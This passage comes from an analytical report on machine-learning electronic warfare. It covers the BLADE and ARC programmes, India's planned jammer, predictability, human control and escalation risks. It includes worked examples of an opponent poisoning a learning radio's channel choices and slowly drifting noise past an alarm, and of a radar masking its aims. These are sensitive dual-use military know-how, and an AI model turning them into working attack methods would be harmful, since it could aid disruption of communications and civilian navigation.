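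The phrase "without human permission" could also describe quite different arrangements. A crew might decide to jam radars in a particular area and let the jammer choose its response to each one without their approval. Or the software might decide by itself to start jamming, which would give it much more authority. A reader would need a Navy description of what the crew authorises, or a test report that records what the jammer did without them, to tell which arrangement applied.

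Events in combat would not settle the matter either. If an Iranian radar stopped transmitting, its operators might have switched it off to avoid a missile, or an air strike might have destroyed it. Even clear evidence that jamming had worked would not show whether a person or a machine had chosen it.

### Creating responses to unfamiliar signals

DARPA ran two programmes to create countermeasures to signals that were not in any library. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) dealt with radio links, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) dealt with radars.

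DARPA's *BLADE* aims to replace slow, largely manual laboratory work with systems that adapt in the field. The software was to detect and characterise a new radio threat, create a countermeasure, and judge the damage from what it could observe over the air. That last step makes BLADE cognitive in Haigh's sense only if the software uses the judgement to improve its next choice. Like any jammer's software, it has to judge from indirect evidence, which an opponent can fake.

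Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories led the third phase. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to field-test artificial intelligence to counter adaptive electronic warfare* (2014) reported a planned field test with the defence company Raytheon. Test flights had taken place by June 2016. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) describes a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, that carried the learning software on Raytheon's Silencer equipment. The system collected signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links, and worked to characterise and jam adaptive communications.

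By Lockheed Martin's account, carried in RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016), BLADE could counter advanced wireless threats in "minutes, not months". That would meet the slower end of the "seconds to minutes" that Vedula and colleagues thought the Air Force would need in the hardest case.

BLADE provides the strongest public evidence that software can produce a response to an unfamiliar signal outside a laboratory, because its test used a flying aircraft and real signals. But there appears to be no published success rate. It is also unclear how often the software created a new technique instead of adjusting one its designers had supplied, and whether anyone operating the target radios was trying to defeat it.

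ARC attempted something similar against radars. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW) to counter enemy programmable* (2016) reports that ARC had six contractors and describes software that would work with existing equipment, learn what a radar was doing and create a new jamming profile on the spot. The public evidence for ARC comes from laboratories.

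One team paired algorithms from Leidos with equipment from Exelis. ASDNews' *Exelis, Leidos Continue Work to Counter Future Radar Threats* (2015) describes a five-year subcontract, worth up to $15.6 million, under which the two companies would demonstrate the algorithms with hardware in the loop. In such a test, real equipment receives artificial signals from a simulator and responds as it would in flight. The test can expose delays and hardware faults that a pure simulation would miss, but the simulated radar behaves only as its programmers expect.

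BAE Systems led another team. Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* quotes its programme manager, Louis Trebaol, as saying that the second phase had "successfully demonstrated" the ability to characterise and counter advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment. In a closed loop, the radar responds to the countermeasure, and the software can respond again. This is a more demanding test than playing back recordings, which don't react to the software.

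Trebaol said that BAE would next test the technology against the most advanced radars in the US inventory. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) announced $13.3 million for further work that November, and GovConWire's *BAE Secures DARPA Cognitive Electronic Warfare Tech Project Contract Modification* (2016) reported that this would support a move to aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters, which include the F-35. The tests and the move were only plans at that point, and the results of any such tests do not appear to be public. Good results against US radars would still leave some doubt about how the technology would perform against an opponent's radars, because the designers can't learn how those work in the same way.

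### A public contest for radios

In DARPA's unusually open Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (2016 to 2019), teams from universities and companies designed radio networks that had to share a band of frequencies without a fixed allocation. All the networks ran on the same equipment under the same rules, so the results did not depend on each team's account of its own work.

The matches took place in Colosseum, a facility at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland. It had 128 software-defined radios, whose signals passed through computers instead of the air. The computers imitated the effects of distance, movement and reflections on the signals between each pair of radios. Organisers could therefore run the same scenario for different groups of teams, which would be almost impossible outdoors.

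Each network earned points for delivering traffic such as voice and video to the required standard. Networks could share information about their spectrum use through a common protocol. Each network kept its own score only if every network in the match reached a set threshold. Otherwise, all of them received the lowest score in the match. This rule was meant to discourage teams from taking all the frequencies for themselves.

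In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 50 and three networks score 80, 70 and 30. Because the third is below the threshold, all three receive 30. If the strongest network gives up some of its frequencies and the scores change to 65, 68 and 52, each network keeps its own score. The strongest then receives 65 instead of 30, even though it carries less traffic.

GatorWings, a team from the University of Florida, won the final in Los Angeles in October 2019 and received $2 million. The contest showed that independently designed networks could share a band automatically in realistic conditions. It provided much less evidence about electronic warfare, because the scoring gave teams a reason to help one another, whereas a jammer gains when the other side's network fails. The scoring also rewarded delivered traffic regardless of method, so a team could do well with carefully written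 rules and little learning during the match.

### India's planned jammer

India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) wants a jammer for use against cognitive radios. The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios* describes the Smart Communication Jammer System, a large vehicle-mounted system that would detect, classify, locate and jam mobile military radio networks. The requirements include:

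- coverage from 30 to 6,000 MHz in every direction
- a range of 20 km
- the ability to counter radios that change frequency up to 2,000 times a second.

Indian Defence News' *DLRL's Develops New Mobile AI-Driven Jammer Designed To Defeat Next-Gen Cognitive Military* adds a reaction time below five microseconds and a 21-month schedule for delivery and testing. It also reports that three units are "being built", but the Tribune reports that DRDO is still looking for industry partners to help design and develop the system. The Tribune is probably more reliable on the project's progress, because the Indian Defence News account is second-hand.

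A radio that changes frequency 2,000 times a second spends 500 microseconds on each one. Suppose two such radios are close together and 20 km from the jammer. The signal takes about 67 microseconds to reach the jammer, and the jamming takes another 67 to come back. With a reaction time of five microseconds, the jamming arrives about 139 microseconds into each transmission, so the first 28% gets through. Almost all of that delay is travel time. If the radios changed frequency more than about 7,200 times a second, they would always move on before the jamming arrived.

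The jammer would not need to learn to meet any of the published requirements, since fast circuits that follow fixed rules could meet the figures for frequency range, distance and speed. A cognitive radio may also change its power or its way of choosing frequencies, and a jammer might need to learn to keep up. DRDO's *Electronic Warfare*, an official list of development tasks, includes "smart jamming" against software-defined and cognitive military radios, so India's interest is well documented. There appears to be no public evidence yet of how well the jammer works.

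### Ukraine, Russia and China

The war in Ukraine has produced abundant evidence of rapid adaptation in electronic warfare, but little that isolates the effect of machine learning. Both sides jam drones on a large scale. Both have used drones that operators steer through a long fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam. Other drones use a camera and onboard software to reach a target after losing contact with their operators. This autonomous guidance doesn't require the drone to interpret radio signals or learn from jamming.

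Outside observers can mistake quick changes made by people for learning by the equipment. If a drone fails on Monday and the same model gets through on Thursday, an engineer may have changed its frequencies in between. To show that the equipment learned during use, investigators would need its software or a record of its decisions, and captured equipment is rarely available for public study in that much detail.

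Russian press reports have described a command system called Bylina that uses artificial intelligence to help direct electronic warfare units, but no published trials support their claims about what it can do. Chinese researchers publish many studies of radars and jammers that learn, most of them done in simulation. These studies show which problems interest the researchers, but not which methods Chinese forces have adopted.

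### What secrecy hides

Governments have a reason to withhold results, because an opponent who knew which signals a classifier confused could imitate them. In a February 2026 written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Warfare* (2026), Pollard declined to describe another military AI project. He said the ministry does not routinely comment on the development, deployment or performance of AI projects, because doing so could reveal sensitive details about its systems.

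The same secrecy hides the information outsiders would need to judge a system, such as its false-alarm rate, how often it fails against unfamiliar signals, and which actions need a person's approval. It also makes a lack of news about a system hard to interpret. BAE's 2016 plans for ARC, for example, may have led to equipment that is now secret, or the later tests may have gone badly, and the public record would be the same either way.

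Companies have little reason to announce failures. If ten firms each tried a new classifier in flight and only the three that succeeded issued press releases, the public would hear of three successes and no failures. More announcements could therefore mean that the technology is improving, or only that more companies are trying it.

Public evidence does not establish whether any armed force has fielded equipment that creates new countermeasures and learns from their effects during a mission. BLADE's flights make the capability plausible, but the system was tested on a small aircraft in 2016 and could have changed greatly or been abandoned since then. Perhaps only people with access to classified test reports know whether equipment already in service can do this.

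## Predictability when the system learns and the opponent adapts

If an armed force fielded equipment that learned from its own countermeasures, its commanders would want to know in advance what the equipment would do. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" The definition covers correct actions as well as mistakes, so a radio that escapes jamming by moving to a channel nobody expected has still behaved unpredictably.

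### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs, judged against its performance in tests. Operational predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in a real setting. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes a related distinction between reliability, which measures how often a system fails, and predictability, which measures how it will perform in a particular circumstance.

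A system can be technically predictable even when its behavior in the field is hard to predict. Suppose a radio is designed to move to the quietest of 50 channels, and does so in all 10,000 laboratory trials. Its technical predictability is excellent, but nobody can say which channel it will use next Tuesday, because that depends on which one is quietest then. An operator who knows the local radio traffic might narrow it down to three or four.

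Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that operational predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and varies with the surroundings and with how well the people involved understand the system. A specification sheet therefore can't give a single figure for it. UNIDIR has also warned that autonomous systems may not perform in use exactly as they did in testing, and will sometimes fail in ways nobody can anticipate.

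All of this applies to a system whose software never changes. Learning during use affects technical predictability too, because the system in the field is no longer quite the one engineers tested.

### Identical units, different experience

In an invented example, two radios, A and B, leave the factory with the same software. Each radio keeps a value for channel 4 and a value for channel 9, both starting at 0. It uses the channel with the higher value, or channel 4 if the values are equal. Like the three-channel radio described earlier, it moves that channel's value halfway towards +1 after a success or −1 after a failure. Both channels are clear, but a passing lorry blocks radio B's first message.

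| Message | Radio A uses | A's values (4, 9) | Radio B uses | B's values (4, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel 4: success | 0.5, 0 | Channel 4: failure | −0.5, 0 |
| 2 | Channel 4: success | 0.75, 0 | Channel 9: success | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | Channel 4: success | 0.875, 0 | Channel 9: success | −0.5, 0.75 |

If the channels stay clear, radio A will go on using channel 4 and radio B channel 9, even when the two are parked side by side, because each success reinforces the choice. Neither the design nor the current surroundings explain the difference, so predicting radio B requires its history or its stored values. A planner who had only watched radio A might assign channel 9 to a neighbouring unit, and radio B would then interfere with that unit.

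An engineer can tell what each radio will do from two stored values. That is much harder when a system retrains the last layer of a neural network, which had 1,290 adjustable numbers in the earlier example. The networks on two aircraft could have slightly different numbers and still give the same output for almost every signal, and nobody would know which signals they handled differently until one came up.

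### Corrupting what a system learns

The lorry was an accident, but an opponent can arrange experiences like it, with more lasting effects than misleading a fixed classifier.

Suppose the designers make the radio more cautious, so that each result moves a value only a tenth of the way. An invented jammer then does the following:

1. It blocks one message on channel 4. That channel's value falls to −0.1, and the radio moves to channel 9.
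2. It stays silent for the next 20 messages. They all get through, and channel 9's value climbs to about 0.88.
3. When the radio has something important to send, the jammer starts blocking channel 9. The radio loses seven messages in a row before that channel's value drops below −0.1 and it goes back to channel 4.

Without the silent period, the radio would have left channel 9 after a single failure. The jammer misled the radio by controlling which conditions it observed. Every observation the radio recorded was accurate, so software that checked its data for errors would find none.

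The same thing can happen to a system's estimate of what is normal. Suppose a receiver raises an alarm when noise is more than 20% above its usual level, and updates its estimate of that level by averaging in each new measurement with a weight of one tenth. If an opponent raises the noise by 1% per measurement, the estimate rises too, so the noise is never more than about 10% above it. After 100 measurements the noise is 2.7 times its original level and the alarm has not sounded. A receiver with a fixed estimate would have raised the alarm at the nineteenth measurement.

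Designers can limit the damage by capping how far a learned value may move from the tested one. If the receiver's estimate could rise by no more than half, the alarm would sound once the noise passed 1.8 times its original level. But with this cap, the receiver would also raise constant false alarms if it moved to a place that really was twice as noisy, which is the kind of problem in-mission learning was supposed to solve.

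The opponent has difficulties too. It must know roughly how the system learns and detect which channel the radio is using, and in the first example it let 20 messages through to set up the trap. There appears to be no public account of anyone corrupting the learning of a fielded electronic warfare system. The examples show only that ordinary learning rules make such corruption possible.

### Inferring a system's aims

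An opponent may also try to infer a system's goals to predict its next choice. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019), Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues borrowed a method for this from economics, where researchers since 1938 have studied how to infer shoppers' preferences from what they buy at different prices. In the radar version, the manoeuvres of the observer's drone set the "price" of tracking it, and the radar's sensing effort corresponds to the shopper's purchases.

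Suppose a radar has a budget of 10 and divides its effort between drones A and B. In the first encounter, each unit of effort uses 1 unit of the budget for A and 2 for B. In the second, these amounts are reversed.

| | First encounter | Second encounter | Could the radar have afforded its other choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar X | 6 units on A, 2 on B | 2 units on A, 6 on B | No, it would have cost 14 each time |
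| Radar Y | 2 units on A, 4 on B | 4 units on A, 2 on B | Yes, it would have cost 8 each time |

Radar X's choices make sense for a system with a fixed aim, since it puts more effort into whichever of A and B uses less of its budget per unit. In the first encounter, Radar Y chose 2 units on A and 4 on B, although 4 on A and 2 on B would have been within its budget with some left over. In the second, it chose 4 on A and 2 on B, although 2 on A and 4 on B would have been within its budget with some left over. No fixed aim under which more effort is always better would lead to both choices.

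A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat extends this check to any number of encounters. If a record passes, some fixed aim explains it, and the theorem gives a way to construct aims that fit. A limited record can't single out one aim, but it may narrow the range enough for the observer to predict what the radar will do next. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the observer might then be able to deceive or jam the radar.

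In simulations, the method worked well when the observer could measure the radar's choices exactly, but measurement noise made it much worse. In one test, a radar divided its time among three targets over 20 periods. At first the observer wrongly labelled every radar with randomly changing preferences as cognitive. After software adjusted the manoeuvres over 200 rounds to make them more revealing, this error rate fell to about 20%, with the permitted chance of missing a cognitive radar held at 5%. An observer can therefore learn far more by choosing how to provoke a system than by only listening.

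"Cognitive" here means that the radar pursues a fixed aim as well as its limits allow, so a radar that never learned could pass the test. One that revised its priorities halfway through the test might fail it, so learning could sometimes make a system's aims harder to infer. The study also assumed that the radar did not know anyone was testing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies the approach to several radars at once, to find out whether they are coordinating and what each one's aims are.

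A radar can protect itself by not always making its best choice. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) designed a radar that calculates its best response and then deviates from it until its true aim barely explains its behaviour. The design caps how much performance the radar may give up. In their numerical examples, a small loss of performance largely hid the radar's strategy. However, their observer did not know that the radar might be hiding its strategy, and an observer who suspected this could interpret the same record differently.

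This protection also makes the radar's behavior harder for its own side to understand. An engineer reviewing its log would see a series of slightly poor choices, and would need to know about the masking to tell them from a fault.

### When two adaptive systems meet

When two autonomous systems interact, they can produce a pattern that neither designer intended, even if each follows a very simple rule. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions between such systems can create feedback loops, and that these may be more likely where the systems rely on machine learning.

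Suppose a radio and a jammer share two channels, and both start on channel 1. Before each message, the radio moves to the channel the jammer did not use last time, and the jammer moves to the channel the radio used last time.

| Message | Radio | Jammer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel 1 | Channel 1 | Blocked |
| 2 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 | Gets through |
| 3 | Channel 2 | Channel 2 | Blocked |
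| 4 | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Gets through |
| 5 | Channel 1 | Channel 1 | Blocked, as at the start |

The pair's behavior repeats every four messages, and half the messages get through. Neither rule includes this cycle. The starting position makes no difference, because the cycle passes through all four combinations of channels.

The radio's results change completely with the opponent, although its rule stays the same:

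| Jammer's behaviour | Messages that get through |
|---|---|
| Stays on channel 1 | All, after the first at most |
| Copies the radio's last channel | Half |
| Knows the radio's rule and switches channel every time | None |

In the last case, the jammer predicts that the radio will go to whichever channel the jammer has just left free, and goes there too. If engineers had tested the radio only against a stationary jammer, they would have accurately reported a near-perfect success rate.

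If both sides learn, a radio that recognised the copying could switch channel every time, so that the jammer always blocked the channel the radio had just left and every message got through. A jammer that recognised the switching could then block every message. Predicting the next hour would require knowing both sides' rules and how much of the other's rules each had worked out.

Published simulations only partly represent an opponent that adapts. In Sagduyu and colleagues' two-channel test, the jammer stayed on a channel 80% of the time after blocking a transmission there, and otherwise switched channels 80% of the time. The radio's choices affected the jammer's next move, but those percentages never changed. Liu and colleagues illustrate a radar pulse whose four parts use frequencies labelled 6, 14, 14 and 22 MHz, against a jammer on 6, 6, 14 and 14. After the first part, the jammer's frequencies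 are the same as if it copied the radar's previous one, and it succeeds in the third part only because the radar used 14 MHz twice in a row.

Feedback loops can form without an opponent, for example between two friendly radio links operating near each other. Suppose each link raises its power until its own signal is four times as strong as the background noise, which is 1 unit, plus the interference from the other link. One link alone would need 4 units of power. If each also receives a fifth of the other's power, both increase their power until they settle at 20 units each. If the vehicles move closer and the share rises to three tenths, no power levels let both links meet the target, and each keeps increasing until it reaches its maximum. A trial at the first spacing would show two radios using a lot of power but working normally, with little hint of what happens when they move closer.

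### Whether randomness can satisfy the commander

A commander wants to predict what a system will do, but the two-channel jammer blocks every message because it can predict the radio's next move. The obvious solution is for the radio to choose its moves at random within limits that the commander knows.

In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) calls predictability critical in weapons. She argues that generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks, are highly unsuitable there, partly because of their "uncontrolled non-determinism". Such software can give different outputs for the same input, with no known probability for each. A radio designed to choose between two actions at random also varies its behaviour, but its designers have set the probability of each action.

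If the radio tosses a coin to choose between two channels for each message, and the jammer can cover only one, half the messages get through on average, whatever rule the jammer follows and even if its operator knows about the coin. There is about a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 of 100 messages will get through. With ten equally good channels, the average rises to 90%. The commander can't predict the next channel, but can list the possible ones and plan for the expected losses, which is often enough.

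This protection lowers throughput when no jammer is present and some channels are better than others. Suppose channel 1 carries 3 units of data per message and channel 2 carries only 1. To do as well as possible against a jammer that knows the radio's odds of choosing each channel, the radio should use channel 1 only a quarter of the time. It then averages 0.75 units whichever channel the jammer covers. With the same odds and no jammer, it averages 1.5 units, half of what it would get by always using channel 1.

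Random choice also protects only the decisions that an opponent has to guess in advance. According to Liu and colleagues, modern jammers can detect a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds, much less time than a typical pulse lasts. A jammer that fast can follow a random choice after the pulse has begun, so their radar changes frequency several times within each pulse. In a radio link, both ends also have to follow the same sequence of "random" channels, so an opponent who obtains the key that generates it can predict every channel change.

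Randomness also does not protect a system from misleading experience if the system learns the probabilities of its choices from that experience. An opponent could leave a channel unjammed until the radio used it nine times in ten, then jam it.

How acceptable this is to a commander depends on the options. It hardly matters which of ten approved channels a radio uses. But an option that would disrupt a nearby hospital's emergency radio has to be removed, even if the system is unlikely to choose it. The next section covers how people set such limits. Within those limits, random choice resolves much of the conflict for repeated, low-stakes decisions such as which channel to use. It does not help with decisions such as whether to start jamming, where a commander needs to foresee what the system will do each time.

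### Interference with one's own forces and with civilians

Radio energy also reaches receivers that nobody meant to affect, even when no learning system is involved. During the Falklands War in 1982, the British destroyer HMS Sheffield was using its satellite communications when Argentine aircraft approached. The transmissions interfered with the receiver that should have detected the aircraft's radar. A missile hit the ship and 20 people died, although the interference was only one of several failings. In Iraq, US troops found that jammers meant to stop remote-controlled bombs also disrupted their own radios.

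Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because its signals travel more than 20,000 km and arrive at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. The signal from a one-watt transmitter on the same frequency, 10 km away with a clear path, would be more than 10,000 times as strong. Receivers can use the satellites' codes to pick out their signals from much stronger noise, but enough noise will still block them. Aircraft are more exposed than people on the ground because an airliner at 10 km has a direct line of sight to transmitters more than 350 km away.

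The International Air Transport Association reported that the rate at which aircraft lost GPS signals rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, estimated that false navigation signals affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month in spring 2024 after interference forced two of its aircraft to turn back from the airport, whose landing procedures relied on satellite navigation.

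These figures show how much harm ordinary jamming and deception can do. There is no public evidence that any of the interference came from equipment that learned in use, so they don't show how much harm learning would add.

Learning could make interference worse because a system usually gets no information about the harm it causes. An airliner's crew may lose their satellite position 200 km from a transmitter, but the transmitter's software receives no information about this. If the reward counts only the system's own success, as it did for Sagduyu and colleagues' radio, a setting that disrupts air traffic can score as well as one that doesn't. Learning would then not steer the system away from the disruptive setting, and might even make the system choose it more often.

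It could also make the source harder to find, because a jammer that has since learned something may behave differently when engineers recreate the conditions.

A system that adapts well can also reduce unintended interference, because it can use less power and transmit for less time. When Sagduyu and colleagues' radio lowered its power to avoid the jammer, its neighbours would have benefited too. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the unintended interference caused by learning and non-learning equipment in the same setting.

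### Whether jamming could look like preparation for an attack

The most serious worry about unpredictable jamming is that it could reach the systems a country relies on to detect a nuclear attack and respond to it. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Warning radars, satellites and the links between commanders depend on radio signals.
2. A country planning a surprise attack would have good reason to disrupt them first, so its opponent may treat disruption as a sign that an attack is coming.
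3. An autonomous jammer could disrupt such a system without anyone having decided that it should, for instance by misidentifying a radar or by learning that jamming a shared link works well.
4. The country on the receiving end could not quickly tell an accident from a deliberate act.
5. Its leaders might have only minutes to decide, and could respond before they found out.

If all five hold, autonomous jamming could help to start a war that neither side wanted.

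Two incidents support the second and fourth premises. On 23 May 1967, US warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England suffered interference at the same time. American officers first suspected Soviet jamming, a possible act of war in their view, and the Air Force began preparing extra aircraft. Solar forecasters then reported that a solar flare was responsible. In January 1995, Russian operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket, and some feared it was a missile sent to blind their radars before a larger attack. It was soon clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

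The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's published principles of 2020 included a similar condition about attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond. Neither document specified whether temporary jamming would count as such an attack.

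The third premise is much weaker. Warning radars and command centres are often deep inside a country's territory, beyond the reach of most battlefield jammers. India's planned vehicle-mounted jammer, for example, has a required range of 20 km. Links for nuclear command often use frequencies and waveforms chosen to resist jamming. The risk is greater where one system, such as a communications satellite, serves both nuclear and conventional forces. A jammer's designers can exclude the systems they know about, but an opponent may keep secret which ones serve its nuclear forces.

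A person can jam the wrong radar too, so critics can object that autonomy isn't the cause. The solar flare also shows that a false alarm can happen without a jammer. But a person who jammed the wrong radar could tell their superiors what they had done. If software made the choice, its owners might not know until somebody had read its records, too late to explain it to the other side in the minutes that mattered.

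A further objection is that leaders wouldn't act on jamming alone. They would also look for missile launches, and in both 1967 and 1995 further information ended the alarm. This probably makes a nuclear response to jamming alone very unlikely. It gives less reason to rule out smaller steps, such as putting aircraft on alert, which the other side may then misread.

Frequent accidents might make jamming less alarming, but they would also make it less useful as a warning, and an attacker could hide real preparations among them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in a given week of a crisis is 1 in 1,000, and that jamming of warning radars precedes 90% of attacks. If accidental jamming happens in one week in 1,000, jamming raises the chance of an attack to about 47%. If it happens in one week in 20, jamming raises the chance to less than 2%.

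The country being jammed may also use software to interpret what is happening. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) lists miscalculation among the risks of military AI, meaning uses of AI that lead to wrong or biased readings of a developing situation or an adversary's intent. A system trained on exercises in which jamming always preceded an attack could report an attack with high confidence, because it would have no examples of an opponent's jammer acting by mistake.

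No public record exists of an autonomous jammer disrupting a nuclear warning or command system, so estimates of the risk rest on judgement. The risk is probably small at any given moment and highest in a crisis between nuclear powers whose forces are already jamming each other. Some precautions would take comparatively little effort. Borrie (2023), in *Strategic Technologies*, recommends that nuclear-armed states clarify or restrict behaviour linked to new strategic capabilities, and that they allow more time for decisions in a crisis. For jamming, this could mean telling opponents which kinds of system a state's jammers will not target, and keeping a channel open for reporting mistakes. Both measures would depend on governments knowing what their own jammers were doing.

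## Human control when decisions take less than a second

Commanders and operators can control a radio or jammer in three main ways:

- **Approval of each action:** the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Military writers often call this having a human "in the loop".
- **Supervision with power to stop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it. The human is then "on the loop".
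- **Authorised limits:** people set bounds in advance on frequency, power, place, time and target, and the system acts alone within them. If nobody is watching, the human is "out of the loop" during the action, but somebody has still decided what the system may do.

Writers disagree on what "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) defines "in the loop" as complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" as control only over its planning. By this definition, a person with a stop button could be in the loop. The paper also uses two clearer terms for what happens if the operator does nothing. Under "management by consent" the system takes no action, while under "management by exception" it carries on.

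One system can offer several forms of control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems. In manual mode, the crew identifies each object on the radar. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out threats and the crew decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at any threat that meets set parameters unless the crew halts it. Automatic mode therefore combines authorised limits, in the form of those parameters, with supervision by the crew.

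### Which decisions have to be fast

Haigh expects a cognitive system to interpret signals and choose responses in "seconds or faster", and allows minutes to days for planning and managing the mission. Changes to the waveform can be faster still. This table divides up the decisions, with examples for a radio that is trying to keep its link:

| Decision | Time available | Example | What a person can do |
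|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform change | Microseconds to milliseconds | Move to the next frequency | Approve the options in advance |
| Choice of response | Milliseconds to seconds | Change channel or slow the data rate | Set limits, and sometimes stop it |
| Which emitters the system may engage | Seconds to minutes, or before the mission | Decide whose channels the radio may take over | Approve a list, or each case |
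| Mission aims | Minutes to days | Decide which messages matter most | Decide directly |

The first row leaves no time for individual approval. According to The Tribune, India's planned jammer has to counter radios that change frequency up to 2,000 times a second, so each hop can last as little as half a millisecond. If a person takes 250 milliseconds to press a button after seeing a signal, a radio hopping at that top rate makes 2,000 × 0.25 = 500 hops in the meantime. A radio that waited for approval of each hop would make four hops a second instead of 2,000. The 250 milliseconds include no time for thought, and an operator who studied a display for ten seconds would be 20,000 hops behind.

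A supervisor may also be too slow to stop a radio before it does harm. Suppose it takes four seconds to notice that the radio is behaving oddly, three to decide to stop it and one for the command to arrive. In those eight seconds, a radio that chooses a new response ten times a second makes 80 choices. Stopping it then may be soon enough if the harm builds up gradually, but too late if the radio has already drowned out a distress call.

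Supervising several systems makes this worse. If each radio needs attention every two minutes and each request takes 15 seconds to resolve, eight radios take up all of the supervisor's time, and ten require 150 seconds of work in every 120. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the time available to intervene is consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well a person takes over from an automated system, and often matters more than experience. It warns that greater autonomy can shorten that time while giving each person more to watch.

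### The argument from speed

These figures support a short argument that both opponents and supporters of autonomous electronic warfare can use:

1. Some responses have to be faster than a person can react.
2. People control a response only if someone approves it individually.
3. Therefore, people cannot control those responses.

An opponent would conclude that nobody should build such systems, and a supporter that armed forces must accept less control or lose.

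The first premise is well supported for the fastest decisions. Kulpa, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2017) argued that an electronic warfare system should react within a millisecond, partly because a slow reaction can reveal its strategy. However, they were proposing a cognitive system, and the time available in practice will depend on the opponent. In defending against jamming, *Speak Over the Noise* (2023), an article in the electronic warfare magazine JED, argues that finding free frequencies is beyond human cognition when the jamming changes quickly.

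However, choosing whom to jam may not need to be as fast as choosing a frequency. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial to spectrum* quotes Haigh's warning that "novel emitters can be lethal in sub-minute time frames". Even 30 seconds, which is 60,000 times as long as one of the radio's hops, may be enough for an operator to answer a yes-or-no question if the operator is free, the link works and the system can present the evidence quickly.

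People can control a system without approving each of its actions, so the second premise is too strict. The operators of a radio that changes frequency on a fixed schedule don't approve each hop, but they would still say they control it. Armed forces have also used weapons with autonomous functions for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, lists Patriot and Aegis among the systems that can engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. The use of such systems shows that armed forces accept control without individual approval, but not that this control has always been good enough.

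A person can also make a real decision about a group of outcomes without choosing each one. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Haigh describes a commander who expects to lose 10% of the drones in a swarm but doesn't know which ones. The commander accepts the overall loss and leaves the software to reassign tasks among the remaining drones.

A more reasonable second premise would be that people control a response if it falls within limits they set and they are prepared to accept anything those limits allow. The conclusion then depends on how narrow the limits are. An order to jam three identified radio networks in one valley for 20 minutes fixes the targets, place and duration, which are most of what matters. If the order is to jam anything that appears hostile for the next 24 hours, the choice of targets is left to a classifier, which may mistake a new signal for a known one.

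Learning makes narrow limits more important. If the software is frozen, tests can show which permitted actions it usually takes, so a commander may reasonably leave some undesirable actions within the limits if the software almost never chooses them. Software that learns during the mission may come to prefer one of those actions, so the commander must consider whether every permitted action would be acceptable, including those the system avoided in tests.

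### Whether the Kalman filter is a precedent

Shephard Media reports Haigh as saying that many people are too inclined to say "we will never let AI make decisions in the field", although the Kalman filter is an example of machine learning. The Kalman filter is a standard form of the tracking filter described earlier, and armed forces have relied on such filters for decades without requiring anyone to approve each estimate.

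Her example is a good answer to anyone who objects to all algorithms in the field, but it is a weaker precedent for autonomous jamming, because estimating a signal differs from deciding to disrupt one. If a filter misplaces an aircraft by 100 metres, the next echo can correct the estimate, whereas jamming the wrong radio may prevent a message from ever arriving, and the people affected may have no connection with the fighting.

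The difference is smaller when an estimate directly triggers an action. In Patriot's automatic mode, the system's classification of an object as a missile can be enough for it to fire. Automatic air defence is therefore a closer precedent than the Kalman filter, but the comparison is limited because an incoming missile leaves little doubt about the danger and gives the crew only seconds to respond, while a radar that has just started transmitting may belong to a neutral ship.

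### What authorised limits can contain

People can set several kinds of limit, and each can fail for a different reason:

| Measure | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protected frequencies | Keep the system off channels used for distress calls, navigation or friendly units | Signals spill into neighbouring frequencies, and lists go out of date |
| Power limit | Reduces how far the signal carries | The effect still depends on distance |
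| Place limit | Allows transmission only in an agreed area | The system may misjudge its position, and its signal crosses the boundary |
| Time limit | Ends permission at a set time | Conditions may change sooner |
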